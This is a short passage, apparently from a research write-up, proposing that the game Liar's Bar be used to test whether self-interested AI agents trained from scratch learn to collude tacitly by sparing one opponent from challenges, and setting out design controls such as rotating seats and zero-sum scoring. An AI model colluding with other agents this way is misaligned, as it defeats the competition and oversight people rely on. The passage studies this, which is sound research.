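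Liar's Bar would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train self-interested agents on it from scratch, with names visible and no private channel, and check whether any agent learns to challenge one opponent less often than another in the same situation. They would have to rotate the seats, because only the next player can challenge, and make the scoring zero-sum so that a pair could not profit simply by prolonging the game.
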